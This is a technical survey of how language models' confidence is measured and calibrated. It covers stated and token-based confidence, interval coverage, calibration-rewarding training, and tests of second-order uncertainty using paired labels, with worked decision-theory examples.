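An evaluator can also ask the model for a number. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, prompt the model for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". Because the stated number is made of tokens, an evaluator can combine this approach with token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes averaging over the ten possible digits after "0.", weighting each by the model's probability for it. The digit 7 counts as 0.75, 9 as 0.95, and so on, so a model that gives 60% to 7 and 40% to 9 has a confidence of 0.83.

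Agreement among a model's sampled answers is close to what von Mises meant by a probability, but it is a frequency of the model's own answers, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has 100% agreement. More samples therefore give a better estimate of what the model tends to write without adding evidence about the question.

The share of sampled answers that agree also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at the standard temperature of 1. It gives the more likely answer 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, but only 60% of the time at 2, although its knowledge hasn't changed. Training can shift this share too. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, can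 concentrate most of a model's probability on a single output. This raises agreement even on questions where that output is wrong.

Small samples add error. If a model gives some answer 70% of the time, that answer will appear in all five of five samples 17% of the time, and in two or fewer 16% of the time.

### Calibration on questions with known answers

Most studies of language models' calibration report the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the answers into groups by confidence, usually ten, and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. An ECE of 0.30 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 30 percentage points on average.

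A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so many studies also report the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, which gave 20 combinations with 734 to 1,155 answers each. They kept each answer fixed and compared the model's stated confidence with the answer's token probability. They calculated that probability twice, once with the answer following the bare question and once with it following the prompt that had produced it.

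| Confidence score for the same answers | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in words | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The two token scores have almost the same ECE, but one is usually below the model's accuracy and the other is always above it. After the bare question, the token probability averaged 0.149 and was below the accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt, it averaged 0.732 and was above the accuracy in all 20. In eight combinations, the choice of prompt determined whether stated confidence or token probability looked better calibrated. A reported token probability therefore means little without the text that came before the answer.

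Small models' stated confidence is often close to useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not the answer is right. Kim and Kang also gave their models answers to rate, and found that stated confidence hardly distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

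OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 had already suggested that training could cause such problems. GPT-4's token probabilities were well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and less well calibrated afterwards. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to describe their own behaviour accurately, cites growing evidence that models are overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make this worse.

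### Forecasts of events that have since happened

Newer and larger models do better, at least on forecasts. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked eight models 287 yes-or-no questions as of 1 July 2026, after the models' training data ended. One question was whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. The models could search news archives and the web, but only for material published before 1 July.

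| Model, with search | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.058 | 0.173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.110 | 0.181 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.139 | 0.233 |

With 287 questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance if its forecasts were spread evenly over the ten groups. GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore consistent with perfect calibration, but also with real errors of a few percentage points. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would rarely have an ECE as high as 0.110 by chance.

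Good calibration didn't make the forecasts very informative. Answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25, and GPT-6 Astra's score was only about 31% lower. On 76 of the questions, the models did worse on average than a constant 50%, both with and without search. In one case, every published forecast of a film's opening weekend was too high, and search gave the models those same forecasts. Asking a model again in such a case would produce more answers with the same error.

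Wang and colleagues also compared the models with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market, for 54 of the questions. With search, six of the eight models scored about as well as the market. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) reports results for 4,974 other questions. The best model alone had a Brier score of 0.095, against 0.076 for a calibrated external forecast. Combining the two lowered the score to 0.073, so the model added some information. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table because the questions are different.

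Language models can be well calibrated when they have relevant figures to work from. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) had panels of simulated experts, played by GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, predict success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The calibration part of the Brier score was 0.006, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 8 percentage points between predicted and observed rates. The evaluation covered 36,661 task attempts but only 73 predicted rates, and one benchmark supplied 95% of the attempts.

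### Intervals that are too narrow

For questions with numerical answers, an evaluator can ask the model for ranges that should contain the answer 95% of the time, then count how often they do. This is coverage in nearly the sense of Neyman's theory, except that each question is different and the evaluator asks it only once.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small models from several companies on 500 puzzles whose answers are orders of magnitude, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 11 models access to a news archive and asked them to forecast 1,000 quantities that later became known, such as the annual shortfall in silver supply. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models without search for 400 statistics about health, personality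 and jobs.

| Study | Stated level | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 99% | About 65% on average |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 61.5% (DeepSeek v3.2) to 79.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9% to 44% |

All the intervals were too narrow, and the samples were too large for this to be chance. The wording of the questions may partly explain the very poor result in the last row. At least one prompt asked for a population percentage and "a 95% confidence interval". A large survey would report a narrow confidence interval for such a percentage, because the interval covers only sampling error. A model trained on many survey reports might imitate these intervals instead of giving a range that reflects its own uncertainty.

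Asking a model for a higher confidence level doesn't reliably widen its intervals. When Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for 90%, 95% and 99% intervals, they contained the true answer 63%, 59% and 64% of the time. They suggest that the model behaves as if it had access to only part of its own distribution, without the tails. Intervals built from the model's token probabilities for each possible answer did better, at 85%, 89% and 90%. At least for this model, the token probabilities contained information about uncertainty that the written intervals left out.

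More reasoning has had mixed effects. In Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5's 90% intervals from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1 stayed between 76% and 78%. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Model size helped more. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals covered 42.6% of the true values, while those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 covered only 9.5%. For most models, coverage also fell from more than 80% for true values between 1 and 10 to less than 65% for those above 100,000.

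The problem remains when a model has data and statistical software. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave 12 models artificial data sets for which the graders, but not the models, knew the true effect of a treatment. The models wrote and ran their own analyses, often from noisy measurements. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time on both an ordinary and a harder exam. About three quarters of the intervals that missed were well centred but too narrow. GPT-6 Astra came first on the ordinary exam but fourth on the harder one, because its intervals were weaker than its estimates.

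Conformal prediction can correct the average coverage. Hobor and colleagues took 30% of the questions and calculated how far each true value was from the model's estimate, measured in widths of the model's interval. They then found the multiple of the width that would have captured about 95% of those values, and applied it to the remaining questions. Coverage rose to nearly 95% in most cases. The method's guarantee requires the old and new questions to be exchangeable, so it may fail if users start asking about a different subject. The correction can also be crude, because with at most 30 questions from each data set, the multiple depends on the single worst miss.

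### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, and any guess that might be right has a higher average score than "I don't know". Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this kind of scoring is one reason language models give confident false answers, since developers train and select models for high scores. If a wrong answer lost three points instead, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

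Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make the same point about reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. Their alternative requires the model to write a confidence q after each answer, and subtracts the Brier score from the reward for being right. The model receives

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

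p² − (q − p)²

For an answer with probability p of being right, the model earns the highest average reward by reporting a confidence q equal to p. That average is p², so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. When p is 0.7, reporting 70% earns 0.49 on average, and reporting 100% earns 0.40.

The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, an answer correctly given 70% confidence would receive an average penalty of 0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer given 0% confidence would receive none. The logarithmic score can also favor deliberately wrong answers, even when combined with the reward for correctness, because its penalties have no limit. An answer correctly given 50% confidence would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given 0% confidence would earn 0.

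Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which were missing. They then tested it on new questions of this kind and on six unfamiliar question sets, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar task | ECE, familiar task | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | ECE, unfamiliar tasks |
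|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pre-training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model's ECE equaled its error rate on both the familiar task, where it was 37%, and the unfamiliar tasks, as we would expect from a model that gives nearly 100% confidence every time. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the familiar task, its ECE was still better than the untrained model's because its accuracy had risen. On the unfamiliar tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, raising the ECE from 0.40 to 0.46 while accuracy hardly changed.

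Token probabilities were no better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36 on the familiar task and 0.42 on the others. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually reaches an answer while writing out its reasoning, so the final answer's tokens are almost certain given the text before them. For a reasoning model, a high token probability may therefore mean only that the answer matches the reasoning.

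Most of the improvement came from the calibration reward. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its own uncertainty before giving a number reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis.

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is a large improvement on 0.46, but it is still too high for a doctor to rely on the model's stated probabilities. Other methods show a similar drop in calibration on unfamiliar tasks. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a model trained with a Brier reward had an ECE of about 0.16 on the kind of trivia it was trained on and 0.33 on school mathematics. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, the confidence score was the model's average stated confidence across the samples that gave its most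 common answer. Further training reduced the ECE from 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar tasks and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar ones.

The trained confidences can also break the rules of probability. Damani and colleagues asked their model the same question several times and added up its average confidence in each different answer. Only one answer could be right, so the total should have been at most 1. It was close to 1 on the familiar task but often above 1 on unfamiliar ones. If the model bet according to confidences that total more than 1, a bookmaker could sell it a set of bets that was sure to lose money overall. The correctness-only model's totals were even further above 1.

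### Asking for a range of probabilities

A model could instead give a range of probabilities for its answer, as Walley's theory of lower and upper probabilities suggests. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, tried several prompts for this. The simplest has the model state the smallest probability it considers "plausible" and the largest it considers "defensible" for each possible answer. If the lower probabilities add up to more than 1, the program prompts the model again, so the final numbers are consistent partly because inconsistent ones were rejected.

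With another prompt, the model gives ordinary probabilities several times, and the lowest and highest form the range, which is a simple credal set. For comparison, Yang and colleagues also had models set prices for bets that pay a dollar if an answer is correct. The prompt defines each price as the most the model would pay, which is Walley's definition of a lower probability. But it also requires the prices to add up to exactly one dollar, which makes them single probabilities of de Finetti's kind.

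The first test of the prompts used an artificial puzzle and GPT-5 mini. The model saw examples of a hidden rule that replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, then moved the last letter to the front, so that APPLE became RNCCY. Some output letters were randomly put in lower case, and any mix of cases counted as correct. The puzzle allowed separate control over aleatoric uncertainty, which came from the random letter case, and epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as the model sees more examples of the rule.

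With 80 examples, more random lower-case letters made the betting prices more evenly spread but hardly affected the width of the ranges. When the randomness was held fixed, more examples narrowed the ranges roughly in line with the model's error rate, but the uncertainty implied by an ordinary stated probability stayed high even as errors became rarer. In this puzzle, at least, the width of the ranges reflected how much the model could still learn, while the prices reflected randomness it couldn't learn to predict.

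They then gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 200 real questions from each data set and repeated the test five times. They treated a narrower range as greater confidence. The table compares how well each method separated right from wrong answers when every question had a single correct answer.

| AUROC | Agreement among five samples | Single stated probability | Width of stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
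| GPT-5, academic multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5, general knowledge (MAQA) | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5, general knowledge (AmbigQA) | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, academic multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general knowledge (MAQA) | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general knowledge (AmbigQA) | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Stated probabilities, whether single numbers or ranges, did better than agreement among samples, although five samples give only a rough measure of agreement. Ranges did better than single probabilities by about 0.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no better for GPT-5. Part of Gemini's improvement may come from making the model consider other answers. About a third of the gap disappeared when the prompt asked for four possible answers, each with a single probability, and the evaluator used only the top answer's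 probability.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if a model made all its ranges half as wide. These results therefore don't show that the ranges had the right width. Ranges of the same width also get the same score wherever they lie, so a model that gave its answer a probability of 0.05 to 0.15 would count as just as confident as one that gave 0.85 to 0.95. Yang and colleagues add that their approach assumes that models interpret the prompts correctly and report their uncertainty more or less rationally. It also cannot detect an ambiguous question if the model doesn't come up with the alternative answers, and they tested it mainly on short questions with short answers.

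## Testing a system's uncertainty about its own probabilities

Suppose a system reports "70%, give or take 15 points". An evaluator can check the 70% for calibration and use a proper scoring rule to reward the system for reporting it honestly. The "15 points" is the spread of the system's second-order distribution over p, the underlying probability. Nobody observes p, so the evaluator has to judge the spread by outcomes. With only one outcome per case, no scoring rule can reward the system for reporting its spread honestly.

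### Why one outcome per case is not enough

Let Q be the system's actual second-order distribution, with mean m, and let R be the distribution it reports. The evaluator sees only whether the case is positive, so the penalty for R has two possible values, L(R, 1) for a positive case and L(R, 0) for a negative one. For a given p, the expected penalty is

p × L(R, 1) + (1 − p) × L(R, 0)

The system doesn't know p, so it averages this over Q. Since p isn't squared or multiplied by itself anywhere, averaging just replaces it with m:

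m × L(R, 1) + (1 − m) × L(R, 0)

The expected penalty therefore depends on Q only through its mean. Beta(8, 4) and Beta(80, 40) both have a mean of 0.667, so a system with either distribution has the same expected penalty for any given report. A rule that made Beta(8, 4) the best report for the first system would also make it the best report for the second, which should report Beta(80, 40).

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) reach this conclusion for both yes-or-no and numerical outcomes. They word their theorem more strongly, claiming that under certain conditions no rule is even proper. A rule is proper if an honest report does at least as well as any other. Their claim seems too strong. The Brier score of the reported mean meets the first of their conditions, and a system can't improve its expected Brier score by misstating its spread. But misstating the spread doesn't worsen the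 expected score either, so the system has no incentive to report it honestly.

### Evidential deep learning

This is a problem for evidential deep learning, which trains a neural network to output a second-order distribution directly, usually a Beta distribution for yes-or-no outcomes. A common training penalty adds the ordinary logarithmic score, averaged over the reported distribution, to a constant λ times the distance between the reported distribution and a uniform one. The second term is meant to discourage overconfidence.

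We can work out what this penalty rewards. Suppose the network has seen some number of cases that it can't tell apart, and 70% of them were positive. The report with the lowest average penalty is then

Beta(0.7/λ + 1, 0.3/λ + 1)

If λ is 0.1, this is Beta(8, 4), the posterior from 10 cases. If λ is 0.001, it is Beta(701, 301), the posterior from 1,000 cases. If λ is 0, the network does best to put all its belief on 0.7. For any given λ, the network's best report is the same whether it has seen 10 cases or a million, so the spread depends on the designer's choice of λ and not on the evidence.

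Setting λ to one divided by the number of cases would give the correct posterior from a uniform prior, because a posterior minimizes the total logarithmic score plus the distance from the prior. Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale (2026) use this general fact in *Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* to compare neural networks with Bayesian methods. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning a second-order distribution has to be Bayesian and requires a prior.

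### Scoring a range

Reporting a range of probabilities instead of a distribution doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an evaluator scores a range by averaging the Brier scores of its two ends:

| Report | Score if positive | Score if negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

Lower scores are better, so a forecaster whose honest opinion is "0.6 to 0.8" does better to report 0.7, whatever happens.

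Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, show that no rule that scores each report with a single number can be strictly proper for ranges. A rule is strictly proper if the honest report is the only best one. The argument here covers continuous rules for yes-or-no outcomes that are strictly proper for single probabilities, as the Brier score is. Under such a rule, a range receives one score if the event happens and another if it doesn't. If some single probability scores at least as well in both cases, a forecaster loses nothing by reporting it instead of the range. If none does, then someone with a single credence would expect a better score from reporting the range.

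In a talk with the same title, Seidenfeld and colleagues discuss keeping an ordinary proper score but changing the rule for choosing forecasts. Under this rule, called E-admissibility, a forecast is acceptable if it is the best choice for at least one member of the forecaster's credal set. With the Brier score and a range of 0.6 to 0.8, the acceptable forecasts are exactly the numbers from 0.6 to 0.8. An evaluator could therefore learn the range by asking which forecasts the forecaster would accept. But the score applies to only one of those forecasts, so it doesn't reward an honest answer.

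Chau and colleagues also describe a more cautious rule, which chooses the forecast with the best worst-case expected score. For the same range, the rule gives 0.6, the same forecast that someone with a credence of exactly 0.6 would report.

Konek (2023) instead scores an agent by comparing the bets it finds acceptable with an ideal set, which contains every bet that wouldn't lose money given the actual outcome. However, Konek also reports a result by Van Camp that only very simple scoring rules meet three conditions together, and these rules work for a narrow class of opinions.

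### What a second label adds

An evaluator can learn more from two outcomes per case than from one. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. The model gives a probability of 50% to a large group of scans. Every scan in the group may be a toss-up, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't, with the model unable to tell them apart. If one doctor labels each scan, half the labels will be positive either way.

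If two doctors label each scan independently, with 1 for "cast" and 0 for "no cast", the two possibilities look quite different:

| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Variance of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scan is a toss-up | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Half clearly positive, half clearly negative | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1/4 |

If p is the probability that a doctor will label a given scan positive, the probability that both doctors will is p², so the share of 11s in the group estimates the average of p². Subtracting the square of the average p gives the variance of p, which is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 for the toss-ups and 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 for the clear scans.

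Although p is constant for each scan, it can vary between scans in the group, and pairs of labels show how much it varies without p being observed. Bengs and colleagues, by contrast, thought that a meaningful score would require observed values of p, which they held cannot exist even in principle because p is constant.

An evaluator can test "70%, give or take 15 points" in the same way. If the report is right, both labels will be positive in 51.25% of the cases that receive it, compared with 49% if p were exactly 0.7 in all of them. The evaluator needs about 350 pairs of labels for a variance of this size, 0.0225, to be two standard errors from zero.

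The two doctors have to judge independently. If the second doctor always copied the first, the labels would always agree, and a group of 50/50 cases would look like a mixture of clear cases. The labels also record only the doctors' opinions, and two doctors can agree and both be wrong.

### Letting a model see the first answer

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use pairs to train a model. The model predicts two independent answers to the same question, and sees the first before predicting the second. They call this cheating. A model that already knows p learns nothing from the first answer, but a model that doesn't know p can use it to improve its second prediction. Rearranging the earlier formula for how far one positive result moves a credence gives the variance of p:

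P(first positive) × [P(second positive, given that the first was) − P(first positive)]

This is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 for the toss-up scans and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1/4 for the clear scans.

Johnson and colleagues prove that a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated if and only if its mean and variance for p are correct across the cases it treats alike, a property they call second-order calibration. Developers can therefore train the model with an ordinary proper score for pairs, without assuming anything about how p varies.

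The variance also gives a confidence interval for p. In at least 95% of cases, p will be within about 4.5 reported standard deviations of the reported mean. If the mean is 70%, a standard deviation of 15 points gives an interval of plus or minus 67 points, which is useless, while a standard deviation of 1.4 points gives plus or minus about 6. The intervals are wide because they have to hold for any distribution with that variance. As with Neyman's intervals, the 95% is the procedure's success rate.

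Johnson and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 small images, each labelled by at least 50 people. They used the share of people who chose a label as p. For the harder version of the task, they added labels and scrambled the middle of each image. The table compares the variance that each method reported with the actual squared error of its probabilities, both summed over all labels.

| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported variance, harder task | Actual squared error, harder task |
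|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Disagreement among eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best model trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The eight separately trained networks reported the same variance on both tasks, although their error nearly tripled from one to the other. Networks can make similar predictions because they all miss the same pattern. The pair-trained model's reported variance, by contrast, rose with its error.

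The method can also help detect false statements. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with any of several true statements. A statement can have a low probability because the model hasn't learned the digit, or because there are many true things to say about it. Suppose people who know that the digit is 7 say "That is the number 7" 20% of the time. A model that assigns equal probability to all ten digits gives this statement a probability of 2%. If the model's input first shows someone else making the statement, the probability rises to 20%. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 0.1, so the chance that the statement is false is at most 90%. For a model that has learned the digit, the ratio is 1.

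In the experiment, false statements were generally slightly rarer than this limit allowed. But the model sometimes gave ratios above 1, which a calibrated model could never do. A few malformed statements had ratios of about 10,000 or more.

### Calibrating the whole distribution

Two labels per case give the variance of p but not the whole distribution. Suppose half the scans in a group have a p of 0.25 and the rest 0.75. In another group, three quarters have a p of 0.5, one eighth have 0 and one eighth have 1. Both groups have a mean p of 0.5 and a variance of 1/16, and we would need four labels per scan to tell them apart.

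Ahdritz and colleagues call a system higher-order calibrated if, among the cases that receive a given second-order distribution, the true values of p follow that distribution. With k labels per case, a system can approach this with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

Higher-order calibration guarantees that the system correctly divides its uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain if p were known, and epistemic uncertainty, which is about p itself. Ahdritz and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certain outcome. A 50% report therefore has one bit in total, which is all aleatoric for the toss-up scans and all epistemic for the clear scans. A higher-order calibrated system's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty equals the true average aleatoric uncertainty among the cases with the same report.

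One way to achieve this is to take an ordinary model, sort cases into groups by its predictions, and collect several labels for each case in a sample from each group. The system then reports the distribution of label shares it observed in that group. Ahdritz and colleagues tried this on the same 10,000 images, using half to build the distributions and half to test them:

| Labels per image | Average error in aleatoric uncertainty |
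|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 |
| 2 | 0.307 |
| 5 | 0.158 |
| 10 | 0.088 |
| 50 | 0.026 |

Accuracy stayed at about 91% throughout. An ensemble of eight networks had an error of 0.308, about the same as with two labels.

As with ordinary calibration, a system could pass this test by giving every scan the same report, as long as the reported distribution matched the true spread of p over all scans.

### Measuring and correcting the spread

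Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, ask how many pairs it takes to measure a system's second-order calibration error. This error is the average gap between the reported and true means, plus a similar gap for the averages of p². Without some restriction, the estimate may never become accurate, even with more pairs. They avoid this by adding a little random noise to the mean and variance that the system reports. The error of their estimate then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n pairs, and they prove that no method can do much better. The result applies to the system with the noise added, which is the one they propose to use.

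The same data can correct the reports. The corrected mean is the estimated frequency of positives among cases with similar reports, and the corrected variance is the estimated frequency of double positives minus the square of that mean. In a simulation with 20 deliberately undertrained networks and 20,000 pairs, this correction reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04 and raised the correlation between reported and true variance from 0.10 to 0.74.

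Another experiment used labels from 20 workers for each of 300 descriptions of the weather. The task was to find descriptions on which two new workers would disagree. When an auditor could check only 5% of the descriptions, the corrected system found 46.4 disagreements per 100 checked, compared with 30.9 for a system that corrected only the mean. A system with perfect knowledge of the label shares would have found 49.8. Ciosek and colleagues chose the descriptions and built the system's scores so that the variance would matter, so the advantage may be smaller on ordinary data.

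Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a test called epistemic calibration that needs only one label per case. For all the cases that receive the same second-order distribution, let r be the share of positives. The test takes the average squared distance between r and values drawn from the reported distribution, and requires it to equal the reported variance. But that average is

(r − reported mean)² + reported variance

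The variance cancels, so the test only requires r to equal the reported mean. Hoarau proves this equivalence but still presents the test as a check on reported epistemic uncertainty. A system could report "exactly 50%" for the clear X-rays, or "half 0% and half 100%" for the toss-ups, and pass in both cases. The test is still more demanding than ordinary calibration, because it would detect a system whose 70% predictions were accurate only when it reported a small spread.

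Without repeated labels, researchers often judge uncertainty estimates by how useful they are. Chau and colleagues explain that they do this mainly because there is no ground truth to compare the estimates with. For example, researchers let a system refuse the cases it is least sure of and see whether it is more accurate on the rest. Like the AUROC, this refusal test checks the order of the estimates but not their size.

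### When the outcome happens only once

Two doctors can label the same scan, and a programmer can run the same simulation twice. But a health outcome happens only once per patient, as Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge, and an election also happens only once. We can use other elections to check whether a forecaster's 70% is calibrated, but not to tell whether this election had a p of 0.7 or whether elections that looked like it to the forecaster had a p of 0.55 half the time and 0.85 otherwise.

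For a diagnosis, the possible tests depend on what p refers to. If p is the rate of positives for a disease, an evaluator can use two new patients with that disease as a pair. In the earlier example, thousands of diseases have rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. For those with seven positives in 10 cases, the Beta(8, 4) distribution predicts that the next two patients will both be positive 46.2% of the time. If p were exactly 0.667 for all of them, the figure would be 44.4%.

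If p is supposed to be the present patient's own probability, these pairs don't help. Every patient with the disease might have a 0.667 probability of being positive, or two thirds might be bound to be positive and the rest negative. If patients arrive at random, the hospital's records would look the same either way.

A subjectivist like de Finetti wouldn't be troubled by this, because in his view the patient has no unknown probability for the system to be right or wrong about. For a series of exchangeable patients, the spread is an opinion about the long-run proportion of positives, and pairs of patients can test it. For a single outcome, the spread doesn't affect any bet, so a score based on that outcome can't reward it. The subjectivist could still treat "give or take 15 points" as a prediction of how far the credence will move when, say, a biopsy result arrives. An evaluator could check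 this prediction against the actual changes for many patients, without a second outcome for any of them.

A frequentist can accept the spread wherever outcomes repeat, because it then describes how much p varies among cases with the same report. Johnson and colleagues' intervals also have a guaranteed error rate without a prior. Bengs and colleagues' view that second-order learning can't be frequentist is therefore too strong for paired labels. For a single patient, a follower of von Mises would reject both the 70% and the 15 points. A frequentist who believes that the patient has a p could still put an interval around it, but only by assuming a particular relationship between p and the patient's characteristics. Single outcomes can reveal some errors in that assumption, such as a wrong average for older patients, but not how much p varies among patients with identical records.

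## What a system should report, and when a second number changes a decision

Even when nobody can check how much p varies, a doctor has to decide what to do, and for some decisions the spread makes no difference. Suppose an action gains a if the present case is positive and b if it is negative. For a given p, the expected gain is pa + (1 − p)b. Averaging this over a second-order distribution with mean m gives

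ma + (1 − m)b

Any two distributions with the same mean lead to the same choice, whatever their spread. In the earlier doctor example, leaving a sick patient untreated does 3 units of harm and treating a healthy one does 1. If the doctor's credence that the patient is sick is 0.667, treating does 0.33 units of harm on average and not treating does 2. These averages are the same whether the credence rests on 10 records or 10,000.

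The proof assumes that the doctor is deciding about one patient, that a and b don't depend on p, and that nobody can learn more before choosing. If any of these assumptions fails, the mean may not be enough.

### Boxes that pay out 45% of the time

*Probability, knowledge, and meta-probability* (Chapman, 2013) describes a player with a hundred one-dollar coins and a gambling box that returns either two dollars or nothing for each coin. A brown box pays out with probability 0.45. A green box is picked at random from two that look the same, one that pays out 90% of the time and one that never does. A blue box has a fixed payout probability chosen at random between 0 and 0.9.

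For all three colours, the first coin has a 0.45 chance of paying out, so it returns 90 cents on average. If that were the only coin, the player should keep it. With a hundred coins, the colour matters:

| Box | Chance that the first coin pays | Chance that the second pays, if the first did | Average gain from inserting all 100 coins | Average gain from trying one coin and continuing only if it pays |
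|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 0.45 | 0.45 | −$10 | −$4.60 |
| Blue | 0.45 | 0.60 | −$10 | $8.80 |
| Green | 0.45 | 0.90 | −$10 | $35.50 |

A player who inserts every coin regardless loses $10 on average with any colour, because they never use what they learn.

Chapman leaves as an exercise how many failures to accept from a green box before giving up, and the answer is two. After one failure, the box still has a 1 in 11 chance of being the good one, and finding that out would be worth about $79. After two failures, the chance is 1 in 101, and a third coin would lose 29 cents on average. This strategy gains about $38.60, compared with $40 for someone who could see which green box they had.

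Several commenters objected that ordinary expected value already solves the problem. One worked through the case of a player with only two coins and a green box. Keeping both coins leaves the player with $2, inserting both leaves an average of $1.80, and inserting the second only if the first pays leaves an average of $2.26. Chapman agreed that this was the right calculation, but said the two colours still call for different decisions at the same probability. The calculation requires the chance of a second payout after a first, so a player told only "45%" couldn't do it.

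A second-order distribution supplies that chance, but it doesn't show where the distribution came from. In the follow-up, *Probability and radical uncertainty*, the player receives a sealed black box and knows nothing about what is inside. Chapman's method gives its payout probability a flat distribution from 0 to 1. This looks much like the distribution for the blue box, even though the player knows how the blue box was set.

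### Ordering another test, or asking a person

The philosopher Amanda Askell calls a credence resilient if new evidence is unlikely to move it much. In a talk quoted in *Ways of describing the "trustworthiness" of probabilities*, she argues that information is generally worth more when credences are less resilient. But the information must also be able to change the decision. After seven positives in 10, the probability that p is below the doctor's treatment threshold of 25% is about 0.1%, so the doctor would almost certainly keep treating such patients however many more records came in.

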